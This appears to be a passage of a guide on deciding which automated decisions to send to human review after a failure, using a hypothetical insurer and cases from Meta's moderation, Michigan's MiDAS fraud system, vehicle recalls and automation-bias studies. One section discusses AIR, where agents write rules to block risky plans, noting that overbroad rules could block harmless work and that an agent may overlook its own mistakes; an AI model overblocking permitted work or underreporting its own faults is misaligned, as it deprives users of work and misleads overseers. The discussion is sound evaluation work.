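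A claim can also have several documents, while the field describes only one of them, so the insurer's rule should check every document in the claim. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions, dealt with a similar problem in *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*. A user had posted a series of images that together formed a poem on Instagram, which Meta owns. Meta's moderators assessed only the one image that contained slurs, and Meta then wrongly removed part of the post. The Board recommended that moderators see the whole series.

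### Similarity to known failures

A similarity rule doesn't require anyone to say what the failures have in common. Software compares each new claim with a list of confirmed failures and sends it to a person if

highest similarity to any known failure ≥ t

where the similarity usually comes from embeddings and t is a threshold. If the insurer's sample turned up 40 failures, it could put 30 on the list and see how many of the other ten the rule finds.

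The software may measure the wrong kind of similarity. Many multilingual embedding models place a letter close to its translation because the two mean the same thing. A rule based on such a model could select letters in the insurer's language about the same operation and miss foreign letters about a different one. A rule that requires an exact match can miss cases that are nearly the same. When Meta applies one of the Board's decisions to other posts with the same content, some are "similar but not similar enough" for its systems to identify.

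The list itself can contain mistakes, as in the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). Meta keeps banks of images that reviewers have found to break its rules, and its software acts on posts that match them. A reviewer mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence to a bank for criminal organisations, and the software removed copies of it. Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 of the appeals. The appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case.

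A wrong entry would do less harm at the insurer, because each match would only send a claim to a reviewer and waste ten minutes. The insurer can limit the waste by checking which entry selected each claim and deleting entries whose matches the system nearly always decides correctly.

### A language model with a written criterion

If neither a field nor a list of examples will do, a language model can read each case and answer a question about it. Yang and colleagues built a tool for this, called SemSlicer, which works from a criterion as short as one word:

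1. It turns the criterion into a question, either with a template ("Is the text related to …?") or by asking a language model to write one.
2. A person, a model or both can improve the question.
3. It picks eight texts from the data as examples, at random or by grouping similar texts and taking one from each group.
4. A model labels the examples yes or no. This can be the small model that will later do the sorting or a stronger one.
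5. If nearly all the labels are the same, a model can write extra examples of the rarer kind.
6. The small model answers the question for every text in the data.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 groups for which they already had labels. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of selected texts that belong to the group) and recall (the share of the group that it selects):

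F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Texts | Groups | Size of each group | F1, automatic | F1, with human editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech test sentences | 7 | 12–15% of texts | 85.4% | 88.6% |
| Hotel reviews | 6 | 6–25% | 78.7% | 85.3% |
| Product reviews | 5 | 5–61% | 67.4% | 73.7% |
| Online comments | 8 | 0.5–3% | 56.8% | 59.2% |
| All | 26 | 0.5–61% | 71.6% | 75.9% |

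The insurer should pay most attention to the online comments, because its category makes up 2% of claims. When a group is that rare, false alarms can outnumber correct selections even if only a small share of the other texts is wrongly selected. But some apparent false alarms were labeling errors. Yang and colleagues reread 40 from four groups with low precision and judged that 24 did belong. It is also easier to judge whether a document is in a foreign language than whether a comment is about men, the group with the lowest scores.

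The study dates from 2024 and used GPT-4 Turbo for the harder steps and the much smaller Flan-T5 for sorting, so current models would probably score higher. An insurer should still measure its own rule, but F1 is the wrong measure because it doesn't distinguish missed claims from unnecessary reviews. A rule with an F1 of 75.9% could have 100% precision and 61% recall, in which case it would miss 777 of the 2,000 foreign-language claims and leave about 155 errors unreviewed. Most operators would prefer a rule with the same F1 but 100% recall and 61% precision, which would leave no such errors but add 212 hours of unnecessary review.

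Sorting 6,000 online comments cost $0.26 to $1.70 without human editing and up to $9.56 with it, compared with an estimated $432 for paid online workers. It took 7 to 14 minutes on two graphics processors. Sorting claims files would cost more because they are much longer, but still very little compared with ten minutes of a reviewer's time.

The wording of the question needs some trial and error. A researcher who tried SemSlicer first asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words like "she". The researcher actually wanted texts about power imbalance between people, and a second run with that criterion worked much better. For the insurer, "Is this claim foreign?" might select a domestic letter about a holiday accident. "Does any page contain medical text in another language?" is closer to what it needs.

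### Rules that agents write after an incident

Software can write the criterion automatically. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that does this for agents. A developer starts with incident rules that each name a software tool, describe a harmful outcome and explain how to undo it. After each use of that tool, the agent checks whether the outcome has occurred. If so, it repairs what it can, stops the task and writes a new rule to apply to its future plans.

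This second rule turns a description of harm into a test the software can run in advance. In one example, the incident rule describes a sensitive file in an unprotected folder, and the agent's new rule covers plans to copy files from system directories into users' folders. AIR blocks any plan that matches the new rule, but an operator could send the plan to a person instead.

Xiao and colleagues tested what these rules contribute by running three agents, all using GPT-5, through a set of risky tasks three times. The agents had no such rules in the first round. After each incident, they could add a rule or change an existing one.

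| Agent | Tasks | Incidents, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Acts in a simulated home | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Uses a web browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The drop is large, and nine rules were enough to stop 54 incidents, so a typical rule covers several tasks. But the agents repeated the same tasks whose incidents had produced the rules, so the result is good evidence that an incident won't recur in the same form, and weaker evidence about new cases with the same fault. The counts also leave out harmless plans that the rules blocked, and a rule that blocked everything would also bring incidents to zero. In a separate test, AIR wrongly flagged none of 50 safe household tasks as incidents, although each closely resembled a dangerous one, as putting a potato in the microwave resembles putting a fork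 in it.

Xiao and colleagues also had GPT-5 write the incident rules, which people had written before. With these rules, the agents detected between 85% and 96% of incidents. Some rules were too specific. For example, a rule about putting a metal fork in a microwave might not cover other dangerous objects. Others were too vague, such as "microwave may cause a fire hazard". The researchers conclude that people need to check and correct rules written by a model.

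Safe tasks took 40% to 44% longer with AIR's checks running, so Xiao and colleagues suggest a lightweight filter to decide which steps the model needs to check. The insurer could similarly apply the language question only to claims that include a document other than its own forms.

### Low confidence

A confidence rule looks at how sure the system is of its answer and ignores what the case is about. In *selective prediction*, the system decides a case only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and passes the rest to people. Two quantities describe the result:

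coverage = cases the system decides / all cases

selective risk = errors among the cases it decides / cases it decides

Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It lowers selective risk only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones.

Selective prediction takes no account of whether people would do any better. *Learning to defer* does. Developers train a model on past cases for which they have both a person's decision and the correct answer, so that it can estimate who is more likely to be right. It passes a case on if

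P(person is right) − cost of review > P(system is right)

with the cost expressed on the same scale as the probabilities. For a clear letter in French, the estimates might be 95% for a reviewer and 80% for the system, so the case goes to the reviewer unless a review costs more than 15 points. For an illegible scan they might be 55% and 60%, and the system keeps it, although selective prediction would probably have sent it to a person.

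Neither method is a safe response to the insurer's incident. A system that misreads a letter bases its confidence on the same misreading. If it mistakes a covered operation for a cosmetic one, the refusal follows clearly from the policy, and nothing in the calculation indicates doubt. Running the claim several times and checking whether the answers agree doesn't solve this. In the insurer's replay, the system refused the first claim in 18 of 20 runs, so measuring confidence by agreement would give the wrong answer a score of 90%.

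Good average performance can hide the problem. Suppose 3,000 claims fall below the insurer's threshold. They include 300 of the 490 errors on ordinary claims, but only 100 of the 2,000 foreign-language claims and 40 of the 400 errors on those claims. The system decides the other 97,000 claims and gets 550 wrong, a selective risk of 0.6%, which looks excellent. But it gets 360 of the remaining 1,900 foreign-language claims wrong, or 19%. Reviewers have spent 500 hours and caught a tenth of the errors that prompted the review.

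Learning to defer can do better, but only if the training cases include enough failures labeled with the correct answers. If the insurer trains the model on old decisions that nobody has corrected, the model will learn that the system is reliable on foreign letters.

In recent work on agents, Xiao and colleagues suggest that an agent report how confident it is about an incident and pass doubtful cases to a person, but they didn't test this. Their results give some reason to be cautious about a model's judgement of its own work. The agent detected all 25 incidents in which it had posted sensitive files online, but only 19 of 30 cases in which the fault was a missing default case in code it had written. Xiao and colleagues say such gaps arise because the agent often didn't produce the intended fault. But the 30 were supposed to include only tasks in which an incident had occurred, so the agent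 may have overlooked its own mistakes.

A confidence threshold is still useful alongside a rule that describes the failure, but it can't replace one. In the example, the threshold catches 300 ordinary errors that a language rule would never select.

### How Meta selected breast cancer posts

Meta used several of these rules over four years as it tried to stop removing posts about breast cancer. In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram for a breast cancer awareness campaign. It had a title in Portuguese and eight photographs of symptoms, five of them showing nipples. A model trained to detect nudity removed the post, although Meta's rules allowed nudity for this purpose. Meta restored it in December, after the Oversight Board had taken up the case and the campaign had ended.

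The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, from January 2021, attributed an image's mistaken removal to a failure to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in it. It recommended better detection of text in images, a right to appeal to a person, and a continuous audit of a representative sample of automated removals.

Meta disagreed about the cause. It said its system had recognised the words but had few examples to learn from, because posts about breast cancer were rare compared with rule-breaking nudity. It also said it typically automates removals only when the software is at least as accurate as its reviewers. Software can meet that standard on average and still keep failing on a rare kind of post.

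Meta couldn't simply exempt posts that mentioned breast cancer, because people were already adding those words to other nude images to get past its systems. If such posts go to human review instead, a reviewer can still remove the ones that break the rules. Meta also promised more manual review where it was less sure of the automation, which is a confidence rule.

Meta (2021) reported that it made the changes in stages, starting with keywords in the first part of the year and adding a model in the third quarter to recognise when nudity appears in a health context. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, improved detection of breast cancer context from text launched on Instagram in July 2021. From February 25 to March 27, 2023, it helped send to human review an additional 2,500 posts that Meta would previously have removed.

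Meta's figure of 2,500 posts is strong evidence that the rule selected posts, but not that it selected the right ones or most of them. The figure doesn't show how many of those posts reviewers left up, or how many similar posts the software still removed. The rate was also much lower in a different period. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) cites 1,000 additional posts between March 21 and April 18, 2023, or about 34 a day, compared with 83 a day in Meta's figure.

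The rule certainly missed some posts. The Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam* concerns an animated video that had been on Facebook since 2014. Meta removed it nine years later, for unclear reasons. In October and November 2024, Meta removed fifteen breast cancer posts by users in eleven countries, and later restored them all. The Board decided the cases together in May 2025, and Meta acknowledges in its *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) that every removal was a mistake.

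| Type of post | Number |
|---|---|
| Illustrations of symptoms, with visible nipples | 6 |
| Mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos | 5 |
| Photographs with personal stories in the captions | 4 |

Nine of the posts were on Instagram and six on Facebook. The illustrations resemble the 2020 post, so the changes hadn't fully fixed even the original problem. The photographs of scars, tattoos and patients are different, and a rule designed around symptom charts could easily miss them. That is only a guess, because the Board's decision doesn't explain why Meta removed each post. Several had hashtags such as #breastcancer, so a lack of relevant words can't be the whole explanation.

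Fifteen successful appeals can't show how often the rule fails, because most people whose posts are removed never appeal to the Board. The audit the Board recommended in 2021 could have measured the failure rate, because it would have drawn from all automated removals. Meta said it already did this audit but published no evidence of it, and in 2025 the Board concluded that Meta had not addressed the recommendation.

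## Categories that are too narrow or too wide

If a selection rule is too narrow, the system keeps deciding the kind of cases it gets wrong, as apparently happened with Meta's rule for breast cancer posts. If the rule is too wide, reviewers spend time on cases the system would have decided correctly. An operator can estimate the size of both problems.

### What a wider category adds

The hospital rule captures only 10% of the foreign-language errors, missing 360 of the 400 each month. The other two categories capture all 400, but reviewing every scanned claim takes 3,333 hours a month, compared with 333 for the other category.

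To decide where to stop, the insurer can work out what each widening of the category adds.

| Category | Extra claims | Extra hours | Extra errors inside the category | Hours per extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital concerned | 200 | 33 | 40 | 0.8 |
| Widened to all foreign-language documents | 1,800 | 300 | 360 | 0.8 |
| Widened to all scanned documents | 18,000 | 3,000 | 90 | 33 |
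| Widened to all claims | 80,000 | 13,333 | 400 | 33 |

Extending review from the hospital's claims to all foreign-language documents takes no more time per error found than reviewing the hospital's claims. Widening the category further takes 40 times as long for each additional error, and those errors are all ordinary ones unrelated to the misreading. The average for the whole scanned-document category, only about seven hours per error, partly hides this jump.

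In practice, the insurer doesn't know that there are 400 errors. Reviewers see the errors inside the category, but the capture rate also depends on the errors outside it, which nobody checks for.

### Sampling outside the category

Lawyers use an *elusion test* for this. In US lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and lawyers often use search terms or software to find them among hundreds of thousands of files. They then read a random sample of the documents left over (the null set) and count the relevant ones. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, a law firm's account of one dispute, reports that the court found such a test a reasonable and proportional way to look for documents that the agreed keywords had missed. One side would have to hand over any relevant documents in the sample, and the other could use them to ask for more. Similarly, the insurer should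 correct any wrong decision it finds in its sample and consider whether to widen the rule.

Measuring the capture rate directly would take far more work. e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) explains that lawyers need a random sample with about 400 relevant documents to measure recall, their equivalent of the capture rate, to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. The misreadings affect only 0.4% of the insurer's claims, so a random sample with 400 of them would have to include a whole month's claims.

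An elusion test needs fewer cases because it only has to detect that the rule is missing something. Suppose the insurer has adopted the hospital rule and reviews 300 claims outside it, which takes 50 hours. The chance that none of the missed errors is in the sample is approximately

(1 − missed errors / claims in the group sampled)³⁰⁰

| Group sampled | Claims | Missed errors | Average number in a sample of 300 | Chance of finding none |
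|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims outside the hospital rule | 99,800 | 360 | 1.1 | 34% |
| Other scanned claims | 19,800 | 360 | 5.5 | 0.4% |

If the insurer samples from all 99,800 claims, it has a one in three chance of seeing no sign that its rule misses 90% of the errors. With the same amount of work, a sample from the other scanned claims will almost certainly reveal the problem. The insurer has a reason to look there, because when engineers replayed the first scanned letter, typing it out removed some of the refusals. It should also sample some of the remaining 80,000 claims, in case it has guessed wrong about where the errors are. Repeating the test also helps, since the chance that three monthly samples from all 99,800 claims would all miss the problem is only about 4%.

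The sample also gives a rough estimate of the capture rate. Suppose reviewers find six misreadings in 300 of the other scanned claims, or 2%. That rate suggests about 396 missed errors and a capture rate of 40 / (40 + 396), or 9%. Because the sample is so small, the number of missed errors could plausibly be anywhere from 150 to 850, and the capture rate anywhere from about 5% to 20%. The insurer would reject the hospital rule at either end of that range.

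Reviewers also have to find the cause of each wrong decision in the sample. On average, 300 claims outside the hospital rule contain 1.5 ordinary errors and only 1.1 misreadings of foreign documents. Ordinary errors don't justify widening the rule, so engineers should replay each wrongly decided claim with the document translated and see whether the error disappears.

### What a clean sample means

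Suppose the insurer has adopted the foreign-language rule, and reviewers check 300 of the other 98,000 claims and find no misreadings. If a sample of n cases contains no errors, the highest error rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is about 3/n. Here that is 1%, or about 980 errors a month. The system makes only 890 errors a month in total, so this result provides almost no evidence that the rule is wide enough.

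Reviewers would have to check 7,350 of the 98,000 claims and find no misreadings to show, at the same confidence, that the rule misses fewer than 40 errors and so captures at least 90% of all errors. That would take 1,225 hours, more than three times the category's monthly review load. If they sampled only the 18,000 other scanned claims, checking 1,350 would be enough, but the result would not cover misreadings in the remaining 80,000.

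A range that is acceptable for one category may be far too wide for another. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, an article from ACEDS, an association of legal document specialists, gives an example in which lawyers find 4,000 relevant documents, then three more in a sample of 1,078 from the discard pile. The pile may therefore contain 60 to 810 relevant documents. That would mean the lawyers had found between 83% and 99% of all the relevant documents, which the article describes as adequate. But if the insurer's hospital rule had found 40 errors and missed 60 to 810, its capture rate could be from 5% to 40%.

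The test also depends on reviewers recognising errors. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the leftover documents can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling documents that reviewers have already marked relevant or irrelevant. Sidley, another law firm, describes a patent dispute over neck-worn fans in which the null set included documents that reviewers had read and rejected, as well as those without any search terms.

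For the insurer, this means rereading some claims inside the category. If reviewers wrongly confirm 50 of the 400 bad decisions, the category still has a capture rate of 100%, but human review prevents only 350 errors.

### How a wide category can hide an incomplete repair

A wide category can also make a faulty system look repaired. Suppose engineers reduce the error rate on foreign-language claims from 20% to 5%. The system still gets 100 of these claims wrong each month, and its error rate is two and a half times the restoration bar of 2%. If foreign-language claims are the category, the system fails the test. If scanned documents are the category, foreign-language claims make up only a tenth of it, and the calculation is

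category error rate = 10% × 5% + 90% × 0.5% = 0.95%

The system passes easily, because the 18,000 claims that never had the problem dilute the errors in the 2,000 that did.

| Error rate on foreign-language claims | Errors on them each month | Error rate on all scanned claims | Meets the 2% bar as one wide category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no repair) | 400 | 2.45% | No |
| 15% | 300 | 1.95% | Yes |
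| 5% | 100 | 0.95% | Yes |

A repair that prevents only a quarter of the errors is enough to pass the test. A manager under pressure to clear a backlog could even turn a failure into a pass by widening the category, without changing the system.

The remedy is to review a wide category but separately test the group in which the operator has confirmed the failure, here the foreign-language claims. If the insurer is unsure where the problem ends, it can send all scanned claims to reviewers, but the foreign-language claims must meet the 2% bar by themselves and need their own sample. A random sample of 300 scanned claims would include only about 30 with a foreign-language document. At a 5% error rate, those would contain one or two errors on average, too few to judge the repair.

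Errors can also be diluted within the core. If the system still got 15% of the original hospital's 200 claims wrong, but only 0.5% of the other 1,800 foreign-language claims, it would make 39 errors in 2,000 claims and pass at 1.95%. Patients of the hospital where the first mistake was found would still face a high risk of the same mistake, so the insurer should test that hospital's claims separately too. It can't do this for every group, because each needs its own sample and some would fail by chance, so it should choose a few before the test begins.

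### The Michigan unemployment fraud cases

Michigan's unemployment agency initially limited its look-back to too narrow a category. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and impose penalties. MiDAS was a rule-based system and didn't learn from data. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", which are fixed sequences of conditions, and the agency had written them. Its process had five steps:

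1. It looked for discrepancies between the wages employers reported and the benefits people claimed.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with a deadline of 10 days online or 14 days on paper.
3. If the claimant didn't answer in time, it found intentional fraud by default. Some answers had the same result even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional.
4. It demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
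5. If the claimant didn't pay, it had tax refunds intercepted, and wage deductions could follow.

Some discrepancies existed only because of how the agency calculated wages. According to an earlier opinion in the litigation, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, MiDAS averaged a person's income over a quarter and assigned the average to every week. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight, the formula would assign $500 to every week, and the person would seem to have worked while claiming benefits.

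The agency switched off automated fraud decisions in August 2015 and said trained staff now made all of them. But a lawyer at the Sugar Law Center told Michigan Public (2016) that the state was still deciding cases automatically. The agency was slower to re-examine its old decisions. The governor's office said state law prevented it from reopening cases more than a year old. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, replied that the US Department of Labor had told him this limit didn't apply to cases in which the state hadn't followed federal rules.

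The first review, in 2016, covered only cases that the computer had decided alone. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the system had flagged 53,633 cases, and that the agency reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965 (93%). By December 2016, the agency was refunding $5.4 million to 2,571 people, FOX 17 (2016) reported. Levin called for a review of all cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review*.

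A category limited to decisions made without human involvement would be too narrow, because staff who decided cases could apply the same logic trees as the computer and repeat its mistakes. In the case of Patti Jo Cahoo, an examiner opened the fraud file, and MiDAS then posted a questionnaire to her online account. She said she never saw it. More than a year later, the agency found her guilty of fraud for not responding and demanded $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

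In January 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency extended the review to cases that had involved staff (*UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, 2017). By May, it had reviewed 14,454 of about 28,000 cases and reversed 6,872, or 47.5% of those reviewed. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists the reasons for the reversals.

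| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The original decision relied on wages averaged over a quarter | 72% |
| Staff obtained new information from the claimant | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the original decision | 7.5% |
| There was no overpayment | 5% |
| An appeals body had sent the case back | 0.5% |

Wage averaging thus explained most of the reversals, even though staff had been involved in every one of these cases. The agency might have done better to select for review the cases that used averaged wages, whoever made the decision. That rule would still have missed 28% of the reversals in the May count, which was a good argument for reviewing every case.

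The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished its review of fraud determination cases in August 2017. The final count in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) leaves out 4,955 cases already resolved on appeal.

| How the agency had decided the case | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

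These percentages correspond to about 34,200 reversals of computer-only decisions and about 9,900 reversals of decisions involving an investigator. A category covering all the computer-only cases would therefore have had a capture rate of about 77%. But the first review covered only 22,427 cases and found 20,965, or 48%, of the 43,928 reversals that SBAM's *UIA to Refund $20.8M After Nearly 70% Fraud Cases Overturned* reports.

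The final count also includes many more computer-only cases than the first review. The first review may have missed some, or the agency may have reclassified cases later. Classification could be uncertain, as the court's opinion shows. In the file of another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, the word "batch" marked steps that MiDAS had taken automatically, and several followed within seconds. An agency witness still concluded that an examiner had made the decisions.

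The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. It also reversed decisions based on averaged wages unless the employer could provide weekly figures, because the Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging. The reversal rates therefore measure the share of fraud findings the agency could no longer support, not the share of people who had done nothing wrong. They are still the relevant figures for deciding which cases to reopen.

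The agency could have discovered the problem by rechecking a small random sample of the cases it had left out. If the final reversal rate applied to those cases, staff rechecking 100 of them in 2016 would have reversed about 44.

Even the wider review didn't resolve every case. Steve Gray, who ran a legal clinic for unemployed people, told WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* that the agency was still contesting cases in which people had never received a notice and had taken more than a year to find out. The agency refunded more than $20.8 million. The state later agreed to pay another $20 million in a class action settlement that received final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

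### How vehicle recalls define their populations

When a few cars fail, the manufacturer has to work out which other cars have the same defect. In the United States, it must also explain its answer to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Under the rules in NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), the manufacturer's report has to include:

- how it decided which vehicles to recall
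- how those vehicles differ from similar ones it is not recalling
- how many vehicles may have the defect
- what percentage of them it estimates actually have it.

If new information changes the list of vehicles or their number, the manufacturer has five working days to amend the report.

An operator could keep the same record for its category. The insurer would write that it relied on a random sample of 200 claims, and that the selected claims differ from other scanned claims in the language of a document. It would also write that there are 2,000 selected claims a month and that the system gets about 20% of them wrong. Explaining how the selected cases differ from similar ones is probably the most useful part. In Michigan, the agency would have had to explain why it trusted fraud findings that involved staff.

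General Motors' recall of its L87 engine may have been too narrow. GM attributed bearing failures to quality problems at a supplier and recalled vehicles with engines built between March 2021 and May 2024. By October 2025, NHTSA had 1,157 reports of failures, 173 of them (15%) in vehicles outside the recall, and it opened an investigation of 286,051 more vehicles. In August 2026, it widened the inquiry to engines built after the recalled period, 191 of which had reportedly failed. S&P Global's *NHTSA expands GM engine-failure investigation to nearly 1 million vehicles* notes that the agency must complete such an inquiry before it can seek to require a larger recall.

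Some engines fail for unrelated reasons, so reports from outside the recall don't prove that GM drew the boundary wrongly. Comparing rates is more informative. The reported rate was lower outside the recall but not negligible, at about 0.06% of the vehicles in the October investigation (173 reports), compared with about 0.16% of the 597,571 recalled vehicles. Both figures depend on which owners complain, and the vehicles may differ in age, so a random inspection would be stronger evidence.

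GM also used a narrower test within the recall. Dealers inspected each vehicle to determine whether it would get a different oil or a new engine. Of 499 complaints to NHTSA about failures after the repair, 473 concerned vehicles that had received only the oil change. The inspection may have passed engines that needed replacing. But nobody can tell from these complaints whether the failure rate was higher after an oil change without knowing how many vehicles received each remedy.

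The population of one Honda recall seems to have been too wide. In June 2019, Honda (2019) reported a recall of 13,577 vehicles that had received a certain type of Takata airbag inflator during earlier repairs. A month later, Honda reduced the number to 3,947 in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2019). In Honda's list of the changes, the number of 2003 Pilots fell from 746 to 18.

Honda estimated in both reports that 100% of the vehicles had the defect. If none of the 9,630 vehicles it removed had the defect, the correct estimate for the original population would have been 29%. But Honda's list gives no reason for the reduction. The amended report says that vehicles outside the recall either had another manufacturer's inflator or were already under another open recall, so some of the removed vehicles may still have been dangerous. Honda had identified the vehicles from dealers' warranty,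 repair and parts records, and it may have reduced the number by matching those records more carefully.

In December 2014, Honda cut an expansion of an earlier Takata recall from 3.2 million to 2.6 million vehicles three days after announcing it, according to *Honda Reduces Takata Airbag Expansion to 2.6 Million Cars* (2014). An operator can therefore start with a wide category and narrow it within days or weeks.

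Better records make it easier to avoid a category that is too narrow or too wide. NHTSA required Ford to check whether it had "properly scoped" all its recalls of the previous three years, as part of an agreement that included a $165 million penalty. The Spokesman-Review reports that Ford had expanded a September 2020 recall for faulty rear-view cameras, and that it must spend $45 million of the penalty on improvements, including a system that traces components to individual vehicles. The insurer could similarly log which version of its scanning and translation software processed each claim. If an update to either program turns out to be the cause, the insurer can then select exactly the claims affected.

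### Starting wide or starting narrow

The best argument for starting with a wide category is that the operator learns more. Reviewers establish the right answer for every kind of case in the category, so the operator soon sees which kinds it can return to automation. If the category is narrow, the operator learns nothing about the cases outside it unless somebody samples them. Missing an error is also worse than reviewing a case unnecessarily. The review takes ten minutes, but the error may leave a customer unpaid, and most customers with foreign-language claims never complain.

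The argument for starting with a narrow category is that reviewers are scarce. Reviewing all scanned claims takes 3,333 hours a month, which requires about 21 full-time reviewers. The foreign-language claims alone require two. If the insurer has five reviewers and sends them every scanned claim, they will complete about 4,800 a month and another 15,200 will join the queue. Customers with foreign-language claims will then wait behind thousands of people whose claims the system would have decided correctly.

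A wide review can be short, however. The insurer receives about 600 scanned claims a day without a foreign-language document. In two days, reviewers could check 1,200 of them, which would take 200 hours of work. If they found six errors, the true error rate would probably be below 1.1%, and the insurer could return those claims to automation. If bad scanning were causing errors in 5% of them, reviewers would find about 60. The insurer might spread the checks over more days if the mix of claims varies from day to day.

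Starting with a narrow category and immediately sampling decisions outside it takes even less reviewer time. In 50 hours, reviewers can check 300 past decisions on the other scanned claims. They would expect to find 15 errors at a 5% error rate and one or two at the ordinary rate, so they could tell the two rates apart in most cases. But the system continues to decide these claims in the meantime, and at a 5% error rate it would get 30 wrong each day. The insurer can accept that for reimbursements but not for urgent operations.

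An operator should start with a wide category if errors are hard to reverse or it has reviewers to spare. Otherwise, it should start with a narrow one and sample decisions just outside it on the first day. It should also require less evidence to widen a category than to narrow it. One confirmed misreading outside the category is enough reason to look further, but an operator should not stop reviewing a group in which the failure has already occurred just because a small sample contained no errors.

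An operator can sometimes protect a wide group of people before it has the capacity to review all their cases. In January 2017, when Michigan had yet to review thousands of cases, a federal judge ordered the state to stop all collection from people with a fraud finding from the period in question. The state could resume collecting from a person only after staff had reviewed and confirmed that person's case and sent a new notice, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The insurer could similarly hold back refusals on all scanned claims for a few days while reviewers start with the foreign-language ones. Approvals would go out as usual, and customers who were correctly refused would only hear a little later.

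## Running the human review

The insurer's reviewers protect current claimants by correctly deciding foreign-language claims, which the system gets wrong 20% of the time. They also produce the reference decisions that engineers will later use to test the repaired system. A single decision can serve both purposes, but the two jobs require different ways of working.

### Where the two jobs conflict

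To protect customers, reviewers should work quickly, start with the most urgent claims, use any help they can get and phone the customer if a document is missing. To produce reference decisions, they should review a random sample of claims, take as long as each one needs and not know what the system answered. Phone calls can make a decision less useful as a reference, because they can add information the system didn't have. In Michigan, some reversals relied on new information from claimants that wasn't in the old file. Reviewers should note when a decision depends on such information.

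The most serious conflict is over whether reviewers see the system's answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 online workers label quotes from community discussions by theme. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw labels that a language model had suggested. GPT-4's own labels had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against the labels of people who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 when scored against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions didn't make the workers any faster.

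The effect may be smaller at the insurer, because those labels were matters of interpretation and online workers may defer to the AI more easily than claims staff do. But it would still harm both of the review's jobs, correcting decisions and measuring the error rate. If reviewers confirm half of the 400 wrong answers, 200 customers a month still get a wrong decision, and the insurer records an error rate of 10% instead of 20%.

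### How strongly wrong answers influence people

*Automation bias* is relying too much on an automated answer and discounting evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). About 70% of participants chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

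The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms next to suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

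Both experiments compare bad advice with good advice. Good advice helps people, so the difference overstates how much worse bad advice is than no advice. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, included a group with no advice. They gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food benefits, and set in advance how many of the chatbot's suggestions were wrong.

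| Accuracy of the chatbot's suggestions | Accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

A wrong chatbot suggestion reduced caseworkers' accuracy by two thirds on the questions that the unaided group found easiest. But even the worst chatbots helped on average, because the caseworkers knew so few of the answers. The caseworkers also ignored good advice, getting only 65% of the hard questions right when every suggestion was correct.

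Whether to show reviewers the system's answer therefore depends mainly on who is better at the task. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) analysed 8,723 readings by clinicians in six medical settings. In all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. In settings like these, seeing the answer improves people's decisions. The insurer, however, sent foreign-language claims to people because it expects people to handle them better than the system does.

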